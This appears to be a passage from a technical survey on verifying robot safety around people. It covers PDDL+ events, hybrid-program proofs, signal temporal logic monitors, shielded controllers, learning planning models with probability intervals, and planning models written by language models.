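(:event halt
  :precondition (and (driving) (<= (v) 0))
  :effect (and (not (driving)) (not (braking))
               (assign (v) 0)))

(:event breach
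  :precondition (and (driving) (not (breached))
    (<= (gap) (+ 0.51 (+ (* 0.58 (v))
                         (* 0.15 (* (v) (v)))))))
  :effect (breached))
```

The robot starts 3 metres from the person, moving at 1 m/s, and the goal is to stop without a breach. A plan can consist of a single entry, "brake at 1.7 seconds". The robot then starts braking 1.3 metres from the person and stops about 0.3 seconds later at 1.15 metres. If the entry is instead "brake at 1.8 seconds", the `breach` event occurs at 1.76 seconds, even though the plan has no action at that time.

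When several processes change the same number, their effects add up. A person who walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s can be added to the model without changing any of the robot's actions. The gap then closes at 1.5 m/s, and the breach comes after 1.17 seconds.

Fox and Long define the meaning of PDDL+ by translating each model into a hybrid automaton, a standard tool in the study of real-time systems. A hybrid automaton has modes, such as "driving", "braking" and "stopped". Differential equations determine how numeric variables change within each mode, and jumps lead from one mode to another. Processes become the equations, while actions and events become the jumps. An automaton may normally delay a jump, which would let the robot continue after a breach. To prevent this, the translation adds a clock that starts when an event's precondition becomes true and must stay at zero.

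PDDL+ plans list only actions, so a checker has to infer the events. Fox and Long prove that no algorithm can do this for every plan, because a chain of events can carry out any computation. The problem need not arise in practice. If the model has no chains of events and uses only polynomials and some exponentials, the plan validator VAL can simulate the whole plan numerically and confirm that critical values stay within range.

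A planner may check a plan less thoroughly than the validator does. Fox and Long expect some planners to approximate a process well enough to place actions, but not to find the exact moment of an event. A planner that searches in fixed time steps also leaves gaps between checks again, so it is safer to run a validator on the finished plan.

### Adding chance and noisy sensors

PDDL+, as Fox and Long define it, is deterministic. An author can make the person start walking after exactly one second, but cannot give this a probability of 0.05. The planner also always knows the true gap. RDDL has chance and noisy sensors but no continuous time. Chen and colleagues list PPDDL, RDDL, PDDL 2.1 and PDDL+ as separate extensions of planning, and none of the four has continuous time, chance and noisy sensors together. JANI comes closer, but it cannot hide the state from the planner.

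It may be possible to combine continuous change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus, since work on both already uses it. *A Logical Semantics for PDDL+* (2021) extends the calculus to continuous change and uses it to define the meaning of PDDL+ models. Bacchus and colleagues build their theory of noisy sensors on the same calculus. A planner that combined the two would face the difficulties of both.

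### Proving a rule for every moment

An engineer can try to prove that a control program is safe whatever plan it carries out, instead of checking one plan. Fulton and Platzer do this in *Safe AI for CPS* with hybrid programs, a small language that mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations. In the accompanying logic, the formula [α]φ means that φ holds in every state that program α can reach. This includes all the states between two controller decisions, because a differential equation may run for any length of time up to a limit.

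Their example is a car driving towards a fixed obstacle. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses to accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. An unknown disturbance *d*, which might come from a slope, changes the acceleration by up to d_max. To be able to stop in time, the car needs an obstacle distance of more than

v² / (2(B − d_max))

At 2 m/s, with brakes that decelerate at 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 0.5 metres without a disturbance and 0.67 metres if a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² can act against the brakes.

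Before the car accelerates, the controller has to make sure that there will still be room to brake T seconds later. Suppose T is 0.5 seconds and A is 2 m/s². In the worst case, the car covers 1.25 metres while reaching 3 m/s, then needs another 1.5 metres to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 2.75 metres away. The resulting theorem is that the car never reaches the obstacle, for all values of A, B and T that satisfy the stated assumptions.

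No algorithm can find such proofs for every program, so engineers write them partly by hand, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks them. The proofs cover every disturbance within the limits, however unlikely. Fulton and Platzer argue that ignoring a disturbance with a probability of 5% is unsafe, since it may well occur at some point on a long drive. Because the proofs don't account for probability, hybrid programs are a poor way to state that the probability of contact must be below one in a thousand, but they suit a braking rule that should never fail.

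The theorem also depends on the equations being right. A tool called ModelPlex turns the model into a runtime monitor, which compares each measured movement with what the equations allow. If the brakes are weaker than B, the monitor can report that the car is outside the conditions the proof covers.

### Rules about measured motion

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to recorded or predicted measurements and needs no description of actions at all. It applies the operators □ (always) and ◊ (eventually) to real-valued signals, with time limits in seconds. For example,

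□(gap < 1.24 → ◊[0, 0.4] speed = 0)

requires that whenever the gap is below 1.24 metres, the robot is stationary at some point within the next 0.4 seconds.

STL also measures how well a motion satisfies a rule, and researchers call this measure robustness. If the rule is "the gap is always at least 0.5 metres" and the smallest gap was 0.62 metres, the robustness is 0.12 metres. A negative value means the motion broke the rule. Robustness can also be used to check the rule between sensor readings. If the robot and the person approach each other at no more than 3.6 m/s, and the sensor takes a reading every 0.01 seconds, the gap can dip at most 0.018 metres below the lower of two neighbouring readings. A robustness of 0.02 metres over the readings therefore shows that the rule also held between them, provided the readings are accurate.

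#### EvoPlan

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) uses an STL rule to check the motions that carry out a PDDL plan. The PDDL model contains no speeds or clearances. A language model writes the plan and VAL checks it. Navigation software then turns each action into a series of points on a map, and the system tests these points against the rule before the robot moves. If they fail, the planner replans from the current state.

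The system learns the STL rule from recordings of acceptable driving and from altered copies in which, for example, the robot goes faster or crowds someone. It learned 17 conditions that must always hold from recordings of people steering a robot along pavements. One requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres. Another requires 0.6 metres unless at least three people are nearby, so the robot may pass closer in a crowd.

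These are records of how people drove, not stopping distances. With the values used above, the separation rule requires more than 0.51 metres at any speed, so a robot could satisfy the learned clearance and still be unable to stop for someone who walked into its path.

Nukapotula and colleagues tested learned rules as a filter on existing control policies in simulation. In a driving test, the filter reduced collisions from 14 to 4. In an indoor test of 1,839 episodes, the share that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one policy and from 30.1% to 5.2% for another, with almost no change in how often they reached the goal. The rule is a crude detector that flagged only 52% of 1,696 recorded contacts with people and raised a false alarm in 22% of the recordings without contact.

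The full system ran five simulated factory missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians, and four had no collisions. In the fifth, the densest group of people kept the planner from finding an acceptable new route in time. Runs with 50 pedestrians averaged about 2.5 collisions. Nukapotula and colleagues also ran the system on a wheeled robot in an office, but there a simple clearance check triggered the replanning. The office runs therefore show that the replanning loop works on a real robot, but they do not test the learned rule.

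#### FEARL

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) deals with robots controlled by large neural networks, which are too big for existing verification tools. Its system, FEARL, splits the controller in two. A large network interprets the camera image and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers to a small network. The small network also receives the safety sensors' readings and chooses the robot's action. For indoor navigation, those readings are 11 distances measured by laser.

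The small network has just two layers of 32 units, so software can analyse it before the robot is used. A typical rule forbids driving forward if the laser distances show an obstacle ahead. The analysis looks for regions of sensor readings in which the small network satisfies the rules whatever the large network sends it, so a hallucination in the large network cannot cause a violation there. Outside these regions, a program called a shield checks each action as the robot moves and replaces any that would break a rule.

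In one indoor version, the analysis certified 78.9% of the possible inputs in about 25 minutes. The certification is statistical, with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs are wrong. With the shield, simulated robots broke no rules in any of the tests. The shield lowered one indoor policy's success rate only from 73.1% to 71.3%, but it lowered the rate of another, built on an off-the-shelf robot model, from 80.1% to 68.2%.

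On a real robot, Corsi and colleagues ran 18 episodes with the shield and saw no collisions. Without it, the collision rate was 27.8%. The success rate was 61.1% with or without the shield. With only 18 episodes, zero collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15% at 95% confidence.

FEARL's laser readings give distances but no speeds, so the indoor rules cannot distinguish a chair from a person walking towards the robot. Corsi and colleagues also point out that the system excludes hazards that require understanding the scene, such as a glass cup near the edge of a table.

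### Should the planner or the controller enforce the distance?

The main argument for leaving the separation rule to the controller is that it responds faster than the planner. On the real robot in the EvoPlan tests, the fast safety layer sent a new navigation command a median of 0.22 seconds after a clearance violation, while a new plan took 18 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.35 metres in 0.22 seconds and 29 metres in 18 seconds. The controller can also measure where people are, while a planner uses predictions of where they will be.

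Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, put the rule in a controller that runs 500 times a second. At each step, the controller predicts how close the robot and the person would get if the robot braked now, given the person's current speed and acceleration, and subtracts the 0.25-metre minimum to get a safety margin. It permits only movements that keep this margin from shrinking too fast. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so in theory it never falls below zero. If no permitted movement exists, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

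But a planner that doesn't account for the rule will make bad plans, even if the controller keeps them safe. Parma and colleagues compared their method with a standard controller that can only slow the robot on its fixed path. In a simulation of 15,000 seconds, the standard controller averaged 15% of the intended speed and completed 41 laps. A version of the new controller that could leave the path completed 994 laps, though it strayed far from the route. A planner that assumed full speed would have underestimated the standard controller's times by a factor of almost seven.

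The planner can avoid this by using the rule to predict delays. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the rule into a maximum speed for each distance from the person. With Parma and colleagues' settings, that speed is about 0.56 m/s at 1 metre and 1.41 m/s at 2 metres. If the limit applies in every direction, a direct path of 3 metres that stays 1 metre from someone takes 5.3 seconds, while a detour of 4.2 metres that stays 2 metres away takes 3.0 seconds. Only a planner that takes the rule into account will choose the detour.

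Some hazards come from the plan itself, and no controller of this kind can prevent them. The separation rule requires the same distance whether the robot is holding a sponge or a knife, and it doesn't require the robot to put the knives away before a child comes in. The glass near the edge of the table remains dangerous after the robot has left the room. A robot that has pinned someone against a wall will hold them there when it stops, which is why the standards treat clamping separately from a passing impact. A robot parked in the only doorway satisfies the separation rule because its speed is zero, but the people inside cannot get out. A PDDL3 `always` constraint could keep the doorway clear whenever someone is in the room, without referring to speed or braking.

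## When the model itself is wrong

Every risk and distance in the examples so far depends on the model's assumptions. The separation rule protects a person only if the brakes stop the robot in 0.3 seconds, and two advances from distance 3 carry a contact risk of 0.19 only if the robot slips one time in ten. If either assumption is wrong, a planner can do the arithmetic correctly and still send the robot into someone.

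A model can contain a wrong probability, omit one of an action's possible effects, or lack a fluent. The table gives an example of each for a robot that starts three cells from a person.

| Error | What the model contains | What is true | Contact risk in the model | True contact risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | A slip probability of 0.1 | The robot slips with probability 0.3 | 0.19 for two advances | 0.51 |
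| Missing outcome | Moves of one or two cells | The robot also skids three cells with probability 0.01 | 0 for one advance | 0.01 |
| Missing fluent | The distance to one person | A second person is sitting one cell ahead | 0 for one advance | 1 |

A program could correctly prove every figure in the fourth column, but the proofs would protect people only if the model already allowed for the error, for instance by giving a range of slip probabilities.

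A model can score well on average accuracy and still leave out a possible outcome. Verma and colleagues, whose program learns PPDDL models by testing a robot, measure the average difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones over a sample of transitions. Suppose the robot moves one, two or three cells with true probabilities 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and the model has 0.90, 0.10 and 0. The expected score is about 0.009, close to the perfect score of zero, but the model leaves out the only outcome that can hurt someone on the first move. Verma and colleagues therefore also ask whether a model is complete, meaning that it allows every transition that can happen.

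### Planning for the worst case

Suppose tests show only that the slip probability *p* is between 0.05 and 0.3. Two advances from distance 3 avoid contact only if neither slips, so the contact risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)². This is 0.0975 when *p* is 0.05 and 0.51 when *p* is 0.3.

Satia and Lave proposed MDPs with ranges of probabilities in 1973. Such a model represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities fall within the ranges, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

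The worst case can combine a low slip probability on one move with a high one on the next. Under the policy that advances once and then stops if the robot is already at distance 1, the robot advances again only if it is at distance 2. Working backwards, we find that this second advance causes contact with probability 0.3 at worst. A slip on the first move, from distance 3, takes the robot straight to distance 1, where it stops and avoids contact. The worst case therefore has a slip probability of 0.05 on the first move and 0.3 on the second, so the probability of contact is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. If the slip probability has to be the same everywhere, the worst case is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Letting it vary gives a more cautious result, which may be right for a floor with wet patches.

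Worst-case planning also guards against mistaking a lucky test result for a safer route. Suppose ten routes each have a true contact risk of 0.01, and engineers have tested each one 100 times. Each route has a 37% chance of showing no contact, so at least one of the ten almost certainly will. A planner that compares the observed rates will choose such a route and report a risk of zero. But 100 tests without contact show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 0.03, and a planner that used this bound would not treat the route as risk-free.

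A range can even cover some causes that the model leaves out. If the robot slips with probability 0.05 on dry floors and 0.3 on wet ones, a model with no fluent for wetness is still valid as long as its range for slipping includes both numbers. The planner then has to treat every floor as if it might be wet.

However, ranges don't help when the model omits an outcome. If the model lists only moves of one and two cells, a three-cell skid has probability zero in every MDP it represents, however wide the ranges are, so someone has to add that outcome.

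Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, do this without specifying the outcome. One of their rules for picking up a block from a table has three results: the gripper holds the block (0.8), nothing changes (0.1), or "noise" (0.1). Noise stands for everything too rare or too messy to describe, such as all the ways a tall stack can topple. They meant planners to ignore such events when they are unlikely enough. For safety, an author could instead count all noise as contact. The proof would then cover a skid of any length, but if each advance has a noise probability of up to 0.001, a single advance uses up the owner's whole limit.

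### Learning the ranges from data

In *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, Juba and Stern (2022) extend PPDDL so that an effect can have an interval of probabilities instead of a single one, and call the result PPDDL with imprecise probabilities. Their algorithm, SAM+, learns models in this language from trajectories, which are records of the states a robot passed through and the actions it took. The robot need not have reached its goal, and its policy can be unknown.

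SAM+ treats every fact that held each time the robot performed an action as a precondition of that action. If operators drove the robot fast only on dry floors, the learned model permits fast driving only on dry floors. This is useful because people tend to avoid dangerous combinations, so the data rarely contain examples of what would go wrong. The method works only if the model has a fluent for whether the floor is wet.

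For effects, SAM+ counts. If a fact was false before an action *n* times and became true *k* of those times, the interval for its probability is normally

k/n ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. If a robot slips on 100 of 1,000 advances and δ is 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.057 to 0.143. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 takes about 18,000 advances.

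A fact that never became true gets an interval from 0 to ln(1/δ)/n, so the learned model allows for outcomes that nobody has seen, provided it has fluents for them. After 1,000 advances without contact, the upper bound on the probability of contact is 0.003, which is still three times the owner's limit.

#### A narrow interval can still be wrong

*An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) works through a small case in which a robot fetches coffee in the rain. If the robot leaves the office without an umbrella, it gets wet with probability 0.9. In three of the four initial trajectories, it leaves without an umbrella, and it gets wet in one of those three. SAM+ therefore estimates the probability at 1/3 ± 0.71, a range that includes every possible probability.

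If the data contain each trajectory 100 times, the margin shrinks to 0.07 and the interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.40, far below the true value of 0.9. The formula assumes that the data are a fair sample, but a robot that usually gets wet would not stay dry on two thirds of its trips. Juba and Stern point out that equal counts may be unrealistic, and a more plausible mix gives an estimate of 0.9. An engineer who tests a robot only on clean laboratory floors could get a similarly narrow, wrong interval for slipping.

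#### The other assumptions and the guarantee

SAM+ also assumes that the trajectories show every fluent and that only the robot's actions change the world, so it does not account for a person stepping forward.

It also treats an action's effects on different fluents as independent, which fails for the robot's position. Suppose the model has a separate fact for each distance. From distance 3, an advance makes "at distance 2" true with probability 0.9 and "at distance 1" true with probability 0.1. If these effects are independent, the robot ends up at both distances with probability 0.09 and at neither with the same probability. Juba and Stern suggest merging small groups of linked facts into one fluent with several values. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) drops the independence assumption for actions that have only a few possible outcomes. Each outcome may change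 any number of facts, as when a slip also spills the tea.

If the assumptions hold, SAM+ gives two guarantees. With a suitable choice of δ for each interval, all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals with high probability, however little data there is. With enough data, the model is also useful. Let *p* be the success rate of the policies that produced the trajectories, L their average number of steps, |A| the number of actions and |F| the number of fluents. Worst-case planning then succeeds on new problems of the same kind with probability at least p − ε, if the number of trajectories is at least

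4096 |A|² |F|³ L² / ((1 − ε)⁴ ε⁴) × ln(4|F||A| / δ)

The coffee example has seven actions and five fluents. With five steps and both ε and δ at 0.1, the formula gives about 70 trillion trajectories. That many is certainly enough, but far fewer may do. The theorem is useful because the number grows polynomially, whereas a table with an entry for every pair of states grows exponentially with the number of fluents.

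Most PPDDL planners don't accept intervals, so Juba and Stern also produce an ordinary PPDDL model from the midpoints, with stricter preconditions that exclude poorly tested actions. This model has a weaker guarantee. For plans up to a set length, it overstates the probability of success by a factor of at most 1 + ε. If the model gives a success probability of 0.9995 and ε is 0.01, the true probability could be as low as 0.9896. The probability of failure would then be about 0.01, ten times the owner's limit.

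### What "safe" means here

SAM+ grew out of a simpler method for actions whose effects are certain. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) starts from the most cautious model possible, in which every fact is a precondition of every action and no action has effects. For each recorded action, the method removes the preconditions that did not hold when the robot acted and adds the changes that followed as effects. If the robot has only ever lifted mugs with the lights on, the model requires the lights to be on until someone records a lift in the dark.

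*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extends this to action templates and shows that the number of trajectories needed grows only linearly with the potential size of the model. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) adds effects that depend on the state, such as the cup moving only *when* it is on the tray.

The method can also cope with gaps in the records. Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, apply the rules to a fact only if the record shows it both before and after the action. Suppose a record shows that the carpet was dry before the robot moved the tray but not whether it was dry afterwards. Moving the tray doesn't require a wet carpet, but it may have made the carpet wet, so the model must not yet permit the action on dry carpets.

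For a domain the size of the coffee example but with deterministic effects, their bound requires about 790 trajectories if the records are complete, with ε and δ again at 0.1. If each fact has an independent 50% chance of being recorded in any given state, the bound rises to about 3,200. If some fact is never recorded, no usable safe model exists, because that fact might be a precondition of any action. Le and colleagues also assume that the recorded facts are correct. They consider this reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors, but it does not hold for a range sensor that is wrong one time in five.

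Their definition of "safe" requires that any action the learned model permits be possible in reality, and that any plan that reaches a goal in the learned model also reach it in reality. The definition doesn't mention harm. If the records show a robot shoving aside an occupied chair, the learned model will permit that action, and a plan that includes it is "safe" as long as the chair ends up where the model predicts.

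The guarantee can still help prevent harm if the goal rules out that harm. In the coffee example, the goal requires the robot to be dry at the end. No action dries it, so the robot has to stay dry throughout. A permanent `contact` fact would work the same way, but only if someone included it and the sensors that recorded the trajectories could detect contact.

A cautious model may, however, rule out a task the robot could do. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) therefore learns an optimistic model alongside the cautious one. The optimistic model's plans may fail, but it has a plan for every task that can be done, so a task is impossible if the optimistic model has no plan for it. If it has a plan and the cautious model doesn't, the robot may just need more data.

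### Models written by language models

Learning a planning model from trajectories requires someone to choose the fluents first. A language model can write the whole planning model, including the fluents, from a description. Most experiments in which language models do this use PDDL, or POMDPs written as program code, rather than PPDDL or RDDL.

The hard part is deciding whether the result is correct. The simplest test is whether software can read the model and a planner can solve it. Silveira and Martins (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, warn that a model that passes this test can still misstate the initial state, the goal, the objects or the quantity to optimise. They had a language model write PDDL problems and repair them after automatic checks, then compared the results with reference versions. The share that planners could solve differed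 substantially from the share that matched the reference. Planning problems involving numbers and durations remained hard to get right even when more of them became solvable.

If the description mentions a child near the table and the language model leaves the child out, the problem becomes easier to solve, so a test based on solvability would reward the omission.

*PDDLCoder* (2026) uses a stricter test on 23 domains, requiring the plans to work in a separate simulator. The paper does not claim that the written model means the same as the original, since one description can have several valid encodings. Running a plan tests only the parts of the written model that the plan uses. If the language model left out the fact that a block can fall, the error shows up only when a plan depends on that fact.

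*SPAR* (2025), which deals with flying robots, compares a generated model with a reference model by testing each model's plans in the other. If a plan from the generated model fails in the reference model, the generated model permits too much or predicts the wrong effects. If a plan from the reference model fails in the generated model, the generated model may be too strict. The first kind of failure is more worrying for safety, because a robot that attempts an impossible manoeuvre near a person can hurt them, while one that refuses a possible task is a nuisance.

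Language models also tend to produce a translation when they should report a problem. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), language models wrote PDDL goals even when the domain had no predicates for what the person wanted. If an owner asks for "no hot drinks near the child" and the domain model has no fluent for temperature, the language model should say that the rule cannot be stated, because silently replacing it with a rule about cups would look like a successful translation.

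#### Uncertain worlds

*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a POMDP as four short programs, which model the initial state, transitions, observations and reward. The system, POMDP Coder, starts with ten human demonstrations. It scores each program by coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which the program gives a probability above zero, and prompts the language model to repair the program where it missed outcomes.

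Coverage detects missing outcomes but not wrong probabilities. In one test problem, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears the correct side with probability 0.85. A program with 0.5 or 0.99 in place of 0.85 would also get a perfect coverage score. Curtis and colleagues report that the score indirectly rewards overly broad distributions, which can make the agent inefficient. However, a distribution that is too broad is usually safer than one that is too narrow.

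POMDP Coder matched or beat the other learning methods in all the simulated tests. However, a version that learned only from the demonstrations walked into lava, because no demonstrator had done so and its model did not include dying there. The full version can correct such gaps from its own experience, which is fine in a simulation, but a robot must not have to learn from experience that people can be injured.

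POMDP Coder also needs the hidden states after each run. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its system, Pinductor, scores a model by how well the model's beliefs predict what the agent saw next. With the language model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Pinductor won 83% of episodes in the lava task and 80% in a task with four rooms. An agent using a model from a single request to the language model, without the rounds of scoring and repair, won 8% and 5%.

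Pinductor did worse on a task with blocks, winning 60% of episodes, while POMDP Coder, which had access to the hidden states, won all of them. Six and colleagues traced part of the gap to the rule for what the gripper does at the end of the row. The demonstrations left this rule ambiguous, and practice did not reliably correct errors in it. When the researchers sent the same request fifty times, only 36% of the replies contained an exactly correct model of the blocks.

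Pinductor lists the situations in which its candidate models disagree and shows them to the language model. An engineer could use such a list to decide what to test next. But if every candidate omits the same outcome, they don't disagree about it, so the list won't reveal the omission.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs about models as a general approach to AI safety. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead establish a bound on the probability of harm. A very small example would combine a PPDDL model of the approaching robot, the rule Pr≥0.999(□ ¬contact) and a probabilistic model checker.

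They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions may change after the tests. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

Under the proposal, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, allow for more than can really happen. It should also represent its own uncertainty and the conditions under which it holds, in a form that people can audit. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what a person might do without giving probabilities, so that the proof has to cover every case. Plain PPDDL and RDDL have no construct for this, but an interval from 0 to 1 in imprecise PPDDL has the same effect. The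 specification may also need temporal logic with probabilities, or counterfactual questions that neither PPDDL nor RDDL can express, such as whether the person would have been hurt if the robot had stayed still.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, no model at all, to level 5, where the safety proof holds in every possible world and therefore needs no model. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is on level 1, and a probabilistic causal model that experts have fully audited is on level 3. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Programs written by language models could reach level 2 or 3, and possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them.

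#### Is the physical world too complicated?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough.

A model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct, but someone has to supply ε. For ten steps and a total risk of one in a thousand, ε can be at most about 0.0001, even if the plan has no other risk. Showing that by testing takes about 30,000 independent steps, under the same conditions as in use, with no mismatch between the model and what happens.

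They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show that accurate models are possible. That may be true of such systems, but a household robot can break someone's wrist without planning anything complicated, so the argument does not cover it. Even if a dangerous system did have an accurate model, people might not be able to read or audit it.

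Finally, they say that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the best of the three replies, because an engineer can look at a slip probability of 0.1 and ask where it came from. But proofs and tests fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both for physical robots. A test on a real floor, for example, can reveal a three-cell skid that a proof would miss because nobody thought to include skids in the model.

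Better theorem provers would make verification easier but wouldn't make the world model more accurate. Work on small cases continues, including the PDDL project by Martinez Suñé and Tan Zhi Xuan, who is one of the paper's authors. The project's move towards language-model agents avoids part of the difficulty, because these agents often act in software, which is easier to describe exactly.

### Checking the assumptions while the robot works

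A model that was right during testing can become wrong when the tyres wear or someone mops the floor. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that accurate prediction is not enough for safety assurance, the work of collecting evidence that a system will stay acceptably safe where people use it. An autonomous vehicle tested under certain conditions has to keep checking whether those conditions still hold and work out what a change means for safety.

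Zou also distinguishes correlation from causation. Suppose operators always slow down on wet floors, so the records show the same rate of slipping on wet floors as on dry ones. A model that predicts slips from the floor alone will fit these records perfectly, but a planner that uses it to choose a speed will drive fast on wet floors. Verma and colleagues avoid relying on such records by having their program choose its own tests. Zou proposes a "structural causal world model" to support reasoning about safety from design through daily use.

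Monitoring detects some kinds of error better than others. Suppose the robot counts its slips and stops for inspection if it slips at least 6 times in 20 advances. If the true slip probability is 0.1, as in the model, this raises a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the probability has risen to 0.3, the check detects the change only 58% of the time. A lower threshold would detect more changes but cause more false alarms.

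If the model leaves out three-cell skids, a single one shows that the model is wrong, and the robot can stop at once. But that first skid may already have hit someone. Besides monitoring for such errors, the robot therefore needs to keep enough extra distance from people to make the first skid survivable.

If the model is missing a fluent, the monitor may never trigger. For example, if the robot's software has no representation of a second person, its predictions about the first person can stay correct while the robot pushes the second one over. An independent safety device, such as a bumper switch that cuts the power on any contact, can react without identifying what the robot has hit. This limits how long the robot keeps pushing, but someone still has to choose a speed at which the first contact does little harm.
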